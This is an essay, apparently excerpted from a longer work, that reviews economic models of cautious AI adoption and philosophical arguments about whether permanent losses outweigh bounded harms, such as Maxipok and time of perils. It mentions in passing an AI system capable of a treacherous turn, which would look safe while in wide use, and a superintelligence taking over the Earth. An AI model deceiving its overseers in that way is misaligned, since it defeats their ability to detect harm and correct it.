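Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be larger the more capable the technology has become. A planner who wants the best result for society should adopt it in a sector once

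gain from adopting now > μλη × loss if the sector is stuck.

Here μ is the planner's current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the rate at which a disaster arrives if it is of that kind, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. This probability μ falls with every year that passes without a disaster. The best course is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting with the least dangerous sectors, and typically to speed up later.

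In their illustration, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, and if one is coming it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors that have adopted the new technology get stuck with it. If nothing goes wrong, the planner's estimate of the probability of a disaster falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

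Society should take longer to adopt a technology that improves faster, because its potential damage also grows faster. A short delay also sacrifices only a small part of the total benefit, since so much of it lies in the distant future. With these numbers, the faster technology starts to spread sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but then spreads more slowly. This result depends on the damage being larger than the benefits. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

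Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions, and the timescales depend heavily on their assumptions. The new technology starts out no better than the old one and, in the slower case, is only about 27 per cent better after 40 years, so the planner gives up little by waiting. The model also treats damage as a loss that extra output could make up for, which may not be true of extinction. In the model, a disaster could permanently harm some sectors while the rest of the economy kept growing.

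In the model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the damage they cause. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI that spreads disinformation might be very bad for democracy but profitable for social media companies. If firms bore too little of the damage, some would keep using the technology after a disaster even in sectors where they could easily stop, like the later government in the worked example that deploys the system whatever it learns.

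Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence about harm arrives over time however widely people use the technology. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed it for land. The assumption is plausible for a forest, since people can study its plants or wait to see how many visitors it gets without cutting it down.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, doubts that people can generally learn about AI's harms through "lab learning", before the technology is in real use. He argues that many effects appear only in real use. Researchers in a laboratory might find that AI makes students' work harder to assess, for instance, but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. A new social media algorithm might look harmless at first and then change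 how people behave once millions use it.

His model has two periods. The more widely people use AI in the first, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. The table shows the best level of early adoption when each unit of use brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. It assumes that the second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first, and that laboratory tests have an even chance of detecting harm.

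| Chance that AI is harmful | How people learn about harm | Best early adoption if people can withdraw AI | Best early adoption if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | They don't | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | Laboratory tests | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | Using AI | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | They don't | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | Laboratory tests | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | Using AI | 100% | 46% |

At 30 per cent, using AI is on average slightly better than not using it, and at 35 per cent it is slightly worse. Learning gives people the clearest reason to adopt AI faster when they can withdraw it and can discover the harm only by using it. Even somewhat pessimistic people should then try it, because they can stop if it goes badly and continue if it goes well. If people can't withdraw it, learning makes the optimists more cautious but can still give the pessimists a reason to adopt some AI. Laboratory tests never speed up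 adoption in the model, because people can get the results without using AI.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument is persuasive for harms that people can notice and survive. The same argument would be a poor guide to a system capable of a treacherous turn, because wide use would only make such a system look safe. Acemoglu and Lensman also mention that early adoption might raise the risk, but they leave this for future work. Gradual disempowerment is a harder case, because laboratory tests would probably miss it, but the use needed to discover it might make it irreversible.

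How easily people can withdraw AI is partly up to them. Gans suggests funding several different designs for AI systems, so that people can switch if the dominant design proves harmful. He compares this to nuclear power, where early choices based on military needs shaped which reactors the industry later built. In the worked example, a government that found a way to withdraw the system after a short trial could get most of the benefit of waiting without delaying everything.

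Acemoglu and Lensman propose something similar with their "regulatory sandbox", which lets firms use the new technology freely in sectors where potential damage is low and keeps it out of the others until a set date. They show that a suitable sandbox does better than no regulation. If Gans is right about how people learn, a sandbox could also produce evidence from the low-risk sectors while people could still keep AI out of the dangerous ones. That evidence would be useful only if harms in the low-risk sectors resembled those in the dangerous ones, and people might learn very little from a faulty scheduling program about an AI system that commands an army.

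## How does a permanent loss compare in size with a bounded harm?

The government in the worked example knew that a beneficial AI system would be worth +100 and a harmful one −80. In real decisions people have to estimate such figures, and for a permanent loss the estimate depends heavily on how long humanity will last.

Suppose two harms begin today. Harm A, which might be a war fought with AI weapons, removes 90 per cent of the world's value for one century, after which people recover completely. Harm B, which might be a mild form of the charter that nobody can amend, makes every century 5 per cent less valuable than it would have been, for ever. While A lasts, it does 18 times as much damage each year as B, so B becomes the larger harm only if it lasts more than 18 centuries. People who are willing to add up value over time disagree mostly about whether B would last that long and whether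 the later centuries should count in full.

### Value as the area under a curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (2023), Ord draws humanity's future as a curve of value at each moment against time. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, and the size of a harm is the area between the curve with the harm and the curve without it. On this graph, A is a deep notch one century wide and B is a thin strip that runs to the end.

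People with different moral views can put different things on the vertical axis. A classical utilitarian would use total happiness minus suffering, but others could include art or knowledge, or subtract something for inequality. Ord requires only that people can at least roughly add value up, and that each part of it belongs to a particular time. This rules out some views, such as the view that only the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives matters. The graph also leaves out moral considerations unrelated to value. If an unamendable charter would violate later generations' rights, that is a further reason to oppose B, whatever its area on the graph.

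Ord describes four idealised ways to improve the curve, each with an opposite. In the table, T is how long humanity lasts, and "now", "end" and "average" stand for the value per year at present, at the end and on average.

| Improvement | Opposite | Effect on the curve | Change in total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Delay | Moves it earlier or later by d years | (end − now) × d |
| Speed-up | Slow-down | Compresses or stretches it in time by a factor g | (end − average) × (1 − 1/g) × T |
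| Gain | Loss | Raises or lowers it by a fixed amount h | h × T |
| Enhancement | Diminution | Multiplies its height by a factor g | (g − 1) × average × T |

The formulas for advancements and speed-ups are approximations for small changes, and they assume that the end date stays the same.

B is a diminution with g equal to 0.95. A is like a diminution with g equal to 0.1 that stops after a century. The burnt Picasso is closer to a loss in Ord's sense, because it deprives the world of a fixed amount of value each year. The difference between a diminution and a loss matters if the future is much better than the present. If the average century is ten times as valuable as this one, B removes ten times as much value as it would otherwise, but the amount removed by burning the painting stays the same.

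Ord also points out that lowering the risk of extinction has much the same effect as an enhancement. Raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, which is the same as making every future moment 1.25 per cent better. By the same reasoning, B is as bad in expectation as a 1 in 20 chance of immediate extinction.

### Delay compared with extinction

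The best-known comparison of this kind, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), estimates how many possible lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each one, the loss would be more than 10 trillion possible lives per second of delay. If the people were computer simulations, it would be about 10²⁹ per second.

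Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although these numbers seem to make speed the top priority. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could delay settlement by only years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, preventing B would be worth a delay of more than 50 million years.

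The harm from a delay also depends on what eventually ends humanity. If the end date is fixed, for example by the ageing of the sun, a year's delay replaces a year at the final level of value with a year at today's level. But if humanity is going to destroy itself with some technology, delaying everything by a year also postpones the destruction, so people gain a year at today's level. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that the usual case for hurrying progress is weak because we know so little about which of these is true. Even if the end date were fixed and humanity had a million years ahead of it, most of them at a high plateau of value, bringing all progress forward by a year would be worth only about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future.

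Many writers now use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss of the whole future through extinction. Bostrom originally used the phrase for the loss caused by delay, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*.

### A dangerous world has a short future

Bostrom's comparison assumes that humanity will last billions of years if it avoids the near-term danger. Suppose instead that humanity faces the same chance r of extinction at the end of every century. The expected number of centuries is then 1/r, counting the present one. In centuries of value at today's level, the loss is 0.9 from A and 0.05/r from B.

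| Extinction risk per century | Expected centuries | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5.6% | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9 | 50 |

The permanent loss is the larger harm only if the risk of human extinction stays below about 5.6 per cent per century. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, humanity will probably die out before the permanent loss has done a third as much damage as the bounded harm.

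The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar point about extinction itself in *High risk, low reward*. If the risk is the same in every century, a higher risk doesn't make it more valuable to halve or eliminate this century's risk, although many people who want to reduce existential risk think the risk is very high and assume that this makes their work more valuable. If the risk is 20 per cent, halving it for this century raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and the future beyond this century is worth 5 centuries, so the benefit is half a century. If the risk is 2 per cent, halving it raises the chance of survival by only 1 point, but the future is worth 50 centuries, so the benefit is again half a century. Eliminating all extinction risk for this century would be worth one century, hardly more than preventing A.

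Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of 1 point is worth half a century when the risk is 2 per cent, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20 per cent. Thorstad finds that even lasting reductions don't help much. Cutting the risk from 20 to 18 per cent in every future century would be worth five-ninths of a century.

Growth in value makes more difference. If the second century is twice as valuable as the first, the third is three times as valuable, and so on, the loss from B is 0.05/r². At a risk of 20 per cent, that is 1.25, which is more than the loss from A. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the loss from B is about 11. Thorstad accepts that growth raises the stakes, but notes that it also makes the level of risk matter more. With linear growth, the loss from B would be 12,500 at a risk of 0.2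 per cent, ten thousand times as much as at 20 per cent. He also doubts that value will grow quickly for long, partly because demographers expect the world's population to shrink.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, attributes some of the largest published estimates to not considering risk century by century. In 2013 Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, about 10¹⁶ lives in total. He calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. But this is a reduction in the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to be less than about 2 in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 20 per cent. People today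 may be able to make this century safer, but they have much less control over the ten million centuries after it. The same assumption makes B look enormous, because over a guaranteed billion years it would remove 500,000 centuries of value.

Thorstad's other example concerns protection against engineered pandemics. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if $250 billion were spent to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1 per cent. One of their three methods gave $18 to $50, assuming that without such an extinction 10 billion people would live on Earth for a million years. Thorstad adds the risk of extinction from all other causes. If the total risk is 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If, in addition, the spending reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000, or $1,800 to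 $5,000 if the total risk is 1 per cent per century. The best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100.

These calculations treat every existential catastrophe as extinction, so they don't directly cover a loss like B. But the reasoning also applies to B, because other dangers shorten the future that B would spoil. They don't reduce the damage from A, which all occurs in the first century. People who expect humanity to face a one in five chance of extinction every century therefore have a reason to worry more about bounded harms, at least if later centuries are no better than this one.

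### A time of perils

Most people who consider the present very dangerous don't expect the danger to last. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation that discovers powerful technology passes through a dangerous period, and either destroys itself or learns to live safely. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and thinks it is the best reply to his argument.

If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, the expected number of centuries is 1 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 801. The loss from B is then about 40, far more than the loss from A. The table shows the results if the dangerous period lasts longer. For comparison, it includes the value of cutting this century's extinction risk by a tenth, calculated from Thorstad's formula.

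| Centuries at 20% risk | Cost of B | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 |
| 5 | 17 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to one person's prospects. Someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead if she survives, should try very hard to survive. If she faces the same daily chance for a whole year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

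So the danger must end soon, and the risk must then be very low. A fall from 20 to 0.1 per cent is two-hundredfold. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a fall like this and finds none convincing.

One argument that extinction risk will fall is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, as a person does in growing up. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would lower the risk enough. A world government would have more reason to prevent extinction than any national government because it would represent more people, but he estimates that it would have at most about twenty times more reason.

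Growing wealth is another reason that risk might fall. In a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, as people get richer they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Risk in the model rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model links risk to consumption, whereas the main worries are about technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. Safety research can create dangers of its own, since a method of deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. Countries tend to spend too little on safety because most of the benefit goes to other countries.

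People might also escape the danger by spreading to other planets. This would protect them from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks make up very little of the 1 in 6 total risk that Ord estimates for the next hundred years. Thorstad doubts that settlers on Mars could hold out against a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. He accepts that a civilisation spread over many light years might be much safer, but that is many thousands of years away.

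These are good reasons not to be confident that the perils will end, but B can be the larger harm in expected value even if they probably won't. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that the risk will fall to 0.1 per cent after this century, and otherwise expects it to stay at 20 per cent. For her, the expected loss from B is 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 0.25, or about 2.2, which is still more than twice the loss from A. B remains the larger loss as long as she thinks the chance of that fall in risk is at least about 1.6 per cent. Thorstad's argument would reverse the comparison only if it showed that a safe future is very improbable, though some people would object to letting an unlikely future decide the matter.

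Thorstad leaves aside the suggestion that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. Such an entity, if strong enough to prevent extinction for thousands of years, might also be strong enough to stop anyone from amending the charter. This could make B worse, because humanity would live under it for longer and have less chance of escaping it.

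### Losses that end, and losses that would have happened anyway

So far B has lasted as long as humanity does. If people also have a chance q of escaping it at the end of each century, its expected cost is

0.05 / (1 − (1 − r)(1 − q)).

With r at 0.1 per cent and q at 10 per cent, B causes a loss of about 0.5, so it is a smaller harm than A even though humanity can expect to last 1,000 centuries. At this level of extinction risk, B is worse than A only if q is below about 5.5 per cent.

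Treating a best guess for q as certain would be a mistake, though. Suppose B will probably end after one century but has a 1 in 10 chance of being permanent. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 5, and nearly all of that comes from the less likely case. A limitation that is probably temporary can therefore be worse, in expectation, than a terrible century.

Tarsney adds, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), that an intervention makes a lasting difference only if both the state it brings about and the state it prevents would persist. If campaigners stop the charter this year, but in every later century there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody imposes an identical one, they have only postponed it, by about ten centuries on average. Their success is then worth about 0.5 instead of 50, even if B would have been perfectly permanent. Ord raises the same problem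 for improvements. A scientific discovery benefits everyone who comes after it, but if somebody else would have made it twenty years later, the discoverer has only brought those benefits forward by twenty years.

This problem mostly doesn't apply to extinction, because no one can be around later unless people survive now. For a loss such as B, the value of prevention depends heavily on whether the loss could happen only in this period. Finnveden and colleagues' reason for expecting some kind of lock-in eventually is also a reason to doubt that preventing one attempt achieves much. Prevention would be worth most if the danger is concentrated around the arrival of AGI, or if people could use the extra time to make later attempts less likely.

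Tarsney includes both sorts of persistence in a model that compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on reducing existential risk. Vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000, so the money would save about 333 people, which he counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. For existential risk, he makes the deliberately pessimistic guess that if all of humanity worked only on survival for the next thousand years, its chance of surviving that period would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion.

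The benefit then lasts until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether humanity survived the thousand years. A later extinction would be one such event. Another would be the arrival of an alien civilisation, or the evolution of a new intelligent species on Earth, that would have filled the gap if humanity had died out. If the yearly rate of such events is k, the expected benefit is

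p × ∫₀ᵀ v(t) e^(−kt) dt,

where p is the increase in the chance of survival, v(t) is the yearly value of civilisation at time t, and T is when the universe or the solar system can no longer support intelligent life.

If humanity stays on Earth and keeps producing about 6 billion healthy years of life annually, reducing existential risk beats public health only if k is below about 0.000000012 a year, or roughly one event in 80 million years. If humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the threshold is about 0.000135 a year, or one event in 7,400 years. This second threshold is much easier to meet because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. Over part of the range, a tenfold fall in k makes the benefit about ten thousand times larger.

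The thresholds also depend heavily on the pessimistic guess about how far money can reduce the risk. If $1 million could lower the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and a future Earth held 100 times as much value as today's, the threshold for k could be as high as 0.006 a year even without settling space. Tarsney thinks any k below about 0.01 would be reasonable, and he sees no clear reason to rule out a value as low as 10⁻²⁰. When he allows for this uncertainty, reducing existential risk has a much higher expected value than the alternative, though perhaps only because of tiny probabilities of vast value.

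Tarsney expects changes to institutions and values to fade faster than extinction does, because later people can undo them fairly easily or make the same changes anyway. This is a serious objection to the claim that B is worse than A. It seems right about constitutions and moral movements so far, since none has lasted anything like 18 centuries without changing greatly. But the case for taking B seriously is that AGI might remove the usual causes of change, and we can't tell from the history of human institutions whether it could.

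The loss from A is 0.9 only if people recover completely. If A is a collapse of civilisation, Rodriguez's estimate is that survivors would have a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovering. With later extinction risk at 0.1 per cent, the future after this century is worth 999 centuries. If the chance of recovery is 99.99 per cent, the risk of losing that whole future adds only about 0.1 to the loss from A. If the chance is 97 per cent, the risk adds 30, which makes A more than half as bad as a permanent B. Nearly all of the loss from A in that case comes from the chance that the harm is not bounded.

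### Whether later value counts for less

Economists usually give less weight to gains and losses the later they come, often by several per cent a year. Even a rate of 1 per cent a year reverses the comparison between A and B. At that rate, the present value of the loss from A falls from 90 years to about 57. The loss from B is only 5 years, even if B lasts for ever, because losses after the first few centuries add almost nothing to the total. If humanity never died out, B would be the larger harm only at a rate below about 0.06 per cent a year.

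A constant discount rate has the same mathematical effect as a constant risk of extinction. A rate of 1 per cent a year reduces the value of the future as much as a 63 per cent chance of extinction in each century would. But the reasons for applying the two are different, and Ord discusses them separately.

Some good reasons for discounting apply to money but not to wellbeing. People can invest money and have more of it later, and if future people are richer, an extra dollar will do less for them. Neither is a reason to think that a year of somebody's happiness matters less because it comes later. The 5 per cent that B removes is a loss of value, so these reasons don't justify discounting it.

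Extinction risk is also a good reason to discount future losses, because people can't lose anything from B after they have died out. The calculations above already include this risk through r, so discounting for it again would count it twice. Ord prefers to model the risk explicitly, partly because it may change over time and people may be able to reduce it. Thorstad points out that this kind of discounting is enough for someone who wants to resist longtermism. A constant extinction risk of 20 per cent per century is equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.22 per cent a year, which is enough to make B smaller than A.

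The dispute is over pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. At 1 per cent a year, one death today would count as much as about 150 deaths 500 years from now. Most moral philosophers reject pure time preference, as did the economists Arthur Pigou, Frank Ramsey and Roy Harrod, because when someone is born seems irrelevant to how much she matters. People may be impatient about their own lives, but Ord cites experiments by Shane Frederick which suggest that they are roughly indifferent to when others, including future generations, receive benefits.

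The economist Tjalling Koopmans and others made a technical argument for discounting. They held that without it, the value of an endless future can be infinite, which makes it very hard to compare policies. Ord avoids this problem by considering only futures that end, however late. He adds that discounting wouldn't always solve it, because value could grow as fast as the discount shrinks it.

Discounting is also convenient because it stops very unreliable guesses about events thousands of years away from deciding the result of an analysis. Ord accepts that this is a real advantage when the distant future isn't the subject, but here it is the subject, and a high discount rate would make B small by assumption. The unreliability of the guesses is a reason to test many of them, and perhaps to distrust any single answer, but it doesn't show that a life in the year 4000 matters less than one today.

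A defender of discounting could appeal to partiality instead. Parents may care more about their children than about their descendants forty generations from now, and few people would call this a mistake. But partiality concerns what people owe to those close to them, so it could justify giving A priority without making B the smaller harm.

### The numbers that decide the comparison

The table starts from an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent per century, a bounded harm A, a permanent harm B, constant value per century and no discounting. Each row changes one of these assumptions and shows the point at which the two harms are equal.

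| What changes | B is larger than A if it is | What people know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk per century | Below about 5.6% | Estimates for this century vary widely, and later centuries are guesswork |
| Length of a period with 20% risk | Less than about 20 centuries | There is no agreed reason to expect it to end |
| Chance per century that B ends | Below about 5.5% | Past orders have changed or ended, but none had AGI |
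| Chance per century of the same loss without B | Below about 5.5% | Almost nothing |
| Chance that A prevents any recovery | Below about 5% | A few rough estimates, with no close precedent |
| Yearly discount rate for wellbeing | Below about 0.06% | This is a moral question that data can't settle |

The comparison also depends on how value grows over time and on the assumption that B removes exactly 5 per cent. To measure B's size, people would have to know how good the future would have been without it.

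Several of these quantities can together reverse the result even when none would do so alone. If each century brings a 2 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct, a 2 per cent chance that B ends, and a 2 per cent chance that the same loss would have happened anyway, each figure is well below its threshold. But the combined chance that B stops making a difference is about 5.9 per cent per century, and preventing B is then worth about 0.85, slightly less than preventing A.

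## Does a permanent loss have to be near-total to matter most?

Harm B takes away only 5 per cent of the value of each century, which is too little to count as an existential catastrophe because that requires a drastic loss. People who tried to prevent only existential catastrophes would ignore B, even when its expected loss is larger than that of a terrible century.

### Bostrom's rule of thumb

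Bostrom proposed a rule of this kind in 2002 and called it Maxipok. As he worded it in 2013, anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In *Astronomical Waste* he argued that a risk-neutral utilitarian who adds up everyone's happiness should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

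Maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike. If a catastrophe is a loss of at least half the future's value, a world stuck for ever at 60 per cent of that value is OK, and so is a world that reaches 100 per cent. Ignoring the difference is reasonable only if few futures fall in between. Bostrom similarly wrote in a 2013 reply to a critic that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad.

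In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and argue against it. In their version, intelligent life from Earth will almost certainly add to the universe either almost no value or close to some specific high value, and nothing people do can produce a result in between. To see why this would support Maxipok, suppose every future without a catastrophe is worth between 99 and 100. Improving those futures could then add no more value than raising the chance of survival by about one percentage point.

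Dichotomy looks doubtful at first sight. If one person became dictator of the world under a regime nobody could remove, the future might be anywhere from the worst possible to the best, depending on what she wanted.

### Two ways to improve the future

MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action into two parts. Let Px be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if people take action x, and Kx the expected value of the future if they do avoid it. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for a baseline in which people simply waste the time or money. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, the action changes expected value by

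(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The left-hand term is the action's "existential impact", which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The right-hand term is its "trajectory impact", which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. Maxipok amounts to the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action with nearly the best total impact also has nearly the best existential impact.

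*The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) uses a simpler model with the same two parts. It approximates the expected value of the future as S × F, where S ("Surviving") is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and F ("Flourishing") is the expected value of the future if people avoid that loss. Suppose S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent of the best feasible value, so their product is 8 per cent. Making survival certain would raise the product to 10 per cent, but raising F to 100 per cent would raise it to 80 per cent. If F were already 95 per cent, making survival certain would add 19 percentage points, and raising F to 100 per cent would add only 4. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) accepts that there is more to gain from improving the chance of survival if a surviving world is very likely to get close to the best future.

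### A world government that prevents extinction

MacAskill and Assadi also argue that following Maxipok could do harm. In a case they call Strong World Government, small terrorist groups have gained bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments united, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century would fall from 1 per cent to 0. But the new government would permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times.

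Let the future be worth 1 if humanity survives without the world government. The expected value is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 if the government is not formed and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 if it is. Forming it therefore has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05, a net loss of 0.04. Under maxipok, only the gain counts, so the government should still be formed.

The case is invented, but Bostrom has discussed something similar. Maxwell Tabarrok quotes a paper in which Bostrom writes that civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general ability to deal with extremely destructive inventions. Tabarrok thinks this amounts to recommending such surveillance if preventing existential risk is the only value that counts, though Bostrom doesn't say that it is.

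The world government would be the better choice if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 per cent. The result also depends on the loss lasting for ever while the risk covers only this century. If the terrorist threat returned every century and only the world government could prevent it, humanity without the government would have about a 94 per cent chance of surviving six centuries. From then on, each century would be worth more in expectation with the government than without it. Weapons that exist this century will probably exist in the next, so refusing the government is right only if people can find some other defence fairly soon.

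### Would good societies converge?

In his 2013 reply, Bostrom also gave a reason to believe in Dichotomy, suggesting that many sufficiently good civilisations might "over time asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. Similarly, a society good enough to reach 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to reach 90 per cent.

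Cotton-Barratt's *Beyond Maxipok* gives an argument for something close to this. To get near the best future, people must make many decisions correctly, which they are extremely unlikely to do by chance. Most great futures will therefore come from some process that systematically makes good decisions, and such a process would get nearly all of them right.

Suppose there are 30 independent yes-or-no decisions. People who guess will get all 30 right about once in a billion times. A process that is right 80 per cent of the time will get them all right about once in 800 times, and one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance. If a single mistake ruins almost everything, the futures do fall into two groups. But if each mistake removes only 5 per cent of the remaining value, people who guess will typically make 15 mistakes and keep about 46 per cent of the value, while the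 80 per cent process will typically make 6 and keep about 74 per cent. So the argument works only if mistakes are very damaging as well as likely. Cotton-Barratt holds his view tentatively, and it rests partly on the idea that good reflection tends to lead to the same moral conclusions.

MacAskill and Assadi return to the dictator, who might be immortal. She could discover what was morally best and not care, or she could avoid discovering it because she expected it to change her aims. Even without a dictator, people could fail to work out what was good, or earlier decisions could prevent them from acting on it.

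They also discuss an argument from wealth. As people get richer, they gain less from spending more on themselves, but a moral cause can absorb any amount of money. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln x + y/1,000, where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. She will spend the first 1,000 units on herself and everything beyond that on doing good, so with a million units she gives away 99.9 per cent. In a civilisation rich enough to use whole galaxies, even people with weak moral motives might therefore devote nearly everything to good causes.

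But some selfish desires have no limit either. A person might want to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive will be satisfied once she is, but if many people want this, they could compete without limit. Moral motives may also be mistaken. MacAskill and Assadi imagine believers who fill space with temples to their god. These replies seem right. The argument from wealth gives a reason to expect rich people to spend heavily on their causes, but not that those causes will be good.

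### A ceiling on value

A wide range of futures might be nearly as good as possible, even if nobody aimed precisely at the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this the "easy eutopia" view. Forethought's *Is Eutopia the Default Outcome* compares humanity to an expedition looking for an island. The ship might arrive because it has good navigation, which is like converging on the right values, or because the island is large and close, which corresponds to easy eutopia.

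This would be true if value had a low upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi write the total value of an outcome as

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ),

where each v is one person's wellbeing and f is a function that always rises but never passes its limit, such as the hyperbolic tangent. If the total wellbeing of a flourishing solar system is 3, its value is tanh 3, or about 0.995. A civilisation a million times as large could add only another 0.005.

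Many people's intuitions fit an upper limit on value. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people are alive at any time, wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like, with very little suffering among people, animals or machines. Intuitively, they would not trade this future for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of anything better. An upper limit also stops tiny chances of enormous value from dominating every decision.

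They still don't think it can support Dichotomy. The limit would have to be low enough for most surviving futures to come close to it, but high enough that the world isn't close to it already, or humanity would have little to gain from a long future. A limit also makes the value of what people do today depend on how many happy beings have lived in ancient societies or on distant planets. If there have been a great many, anything humanity can add covers only a tiny, almost straight stretch of the curve, so believing in the limit would barely change someone's choices.

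Suffering causes another problem. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain, and suggest that ten times as many such beings would be about ten times as bad. If so, a gamble that would either end the suffering painlessly or make it ten times larger is worth taking only if the chance of ending it is above 90 per cent. (They say this chance must be below 10 per cent, which appears to be a slip.) If goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, some bad futures could be far worse than others, and making one less bad could be extremely valuable.

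Limiting how good the future can be, but not how bad, would also undermine the case for survival. People could eventually reach about 10²² star systems. If one good solar system comes close to the upper limit on goodness, the worst possible future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good, and even a minuscule chance of it would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. A defender of Maxipok could limit badness too, but would then have to say that once enough people were being tortured, torturing billions more would make hardly any difference.

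### If the best is far better than the rest

The remaining defence of Dichotomy is that the best use of resources may be vastly better than anything else people are likely to do with them. This defence doesn't depend on convergence or a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, it might be a type of computer that produces as much pleasure as possible from each joule of energy. If valorium is vastly better than the alternatives, a civilisation that fills space with it will have an enormously good future, and almost every other civilisation will achieve close to nothing by comparison. For this defence, they require the other likely uses of resources that do some good to be, on average, less than a thousandth as valuable as the best ones.

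Even though almost all possible arrangements of matter have no value, it doesn't follow that people are likely to choose worthless ones. Almost all possible arrangements of matter also aren't working cars, but carmakers still build working cars.

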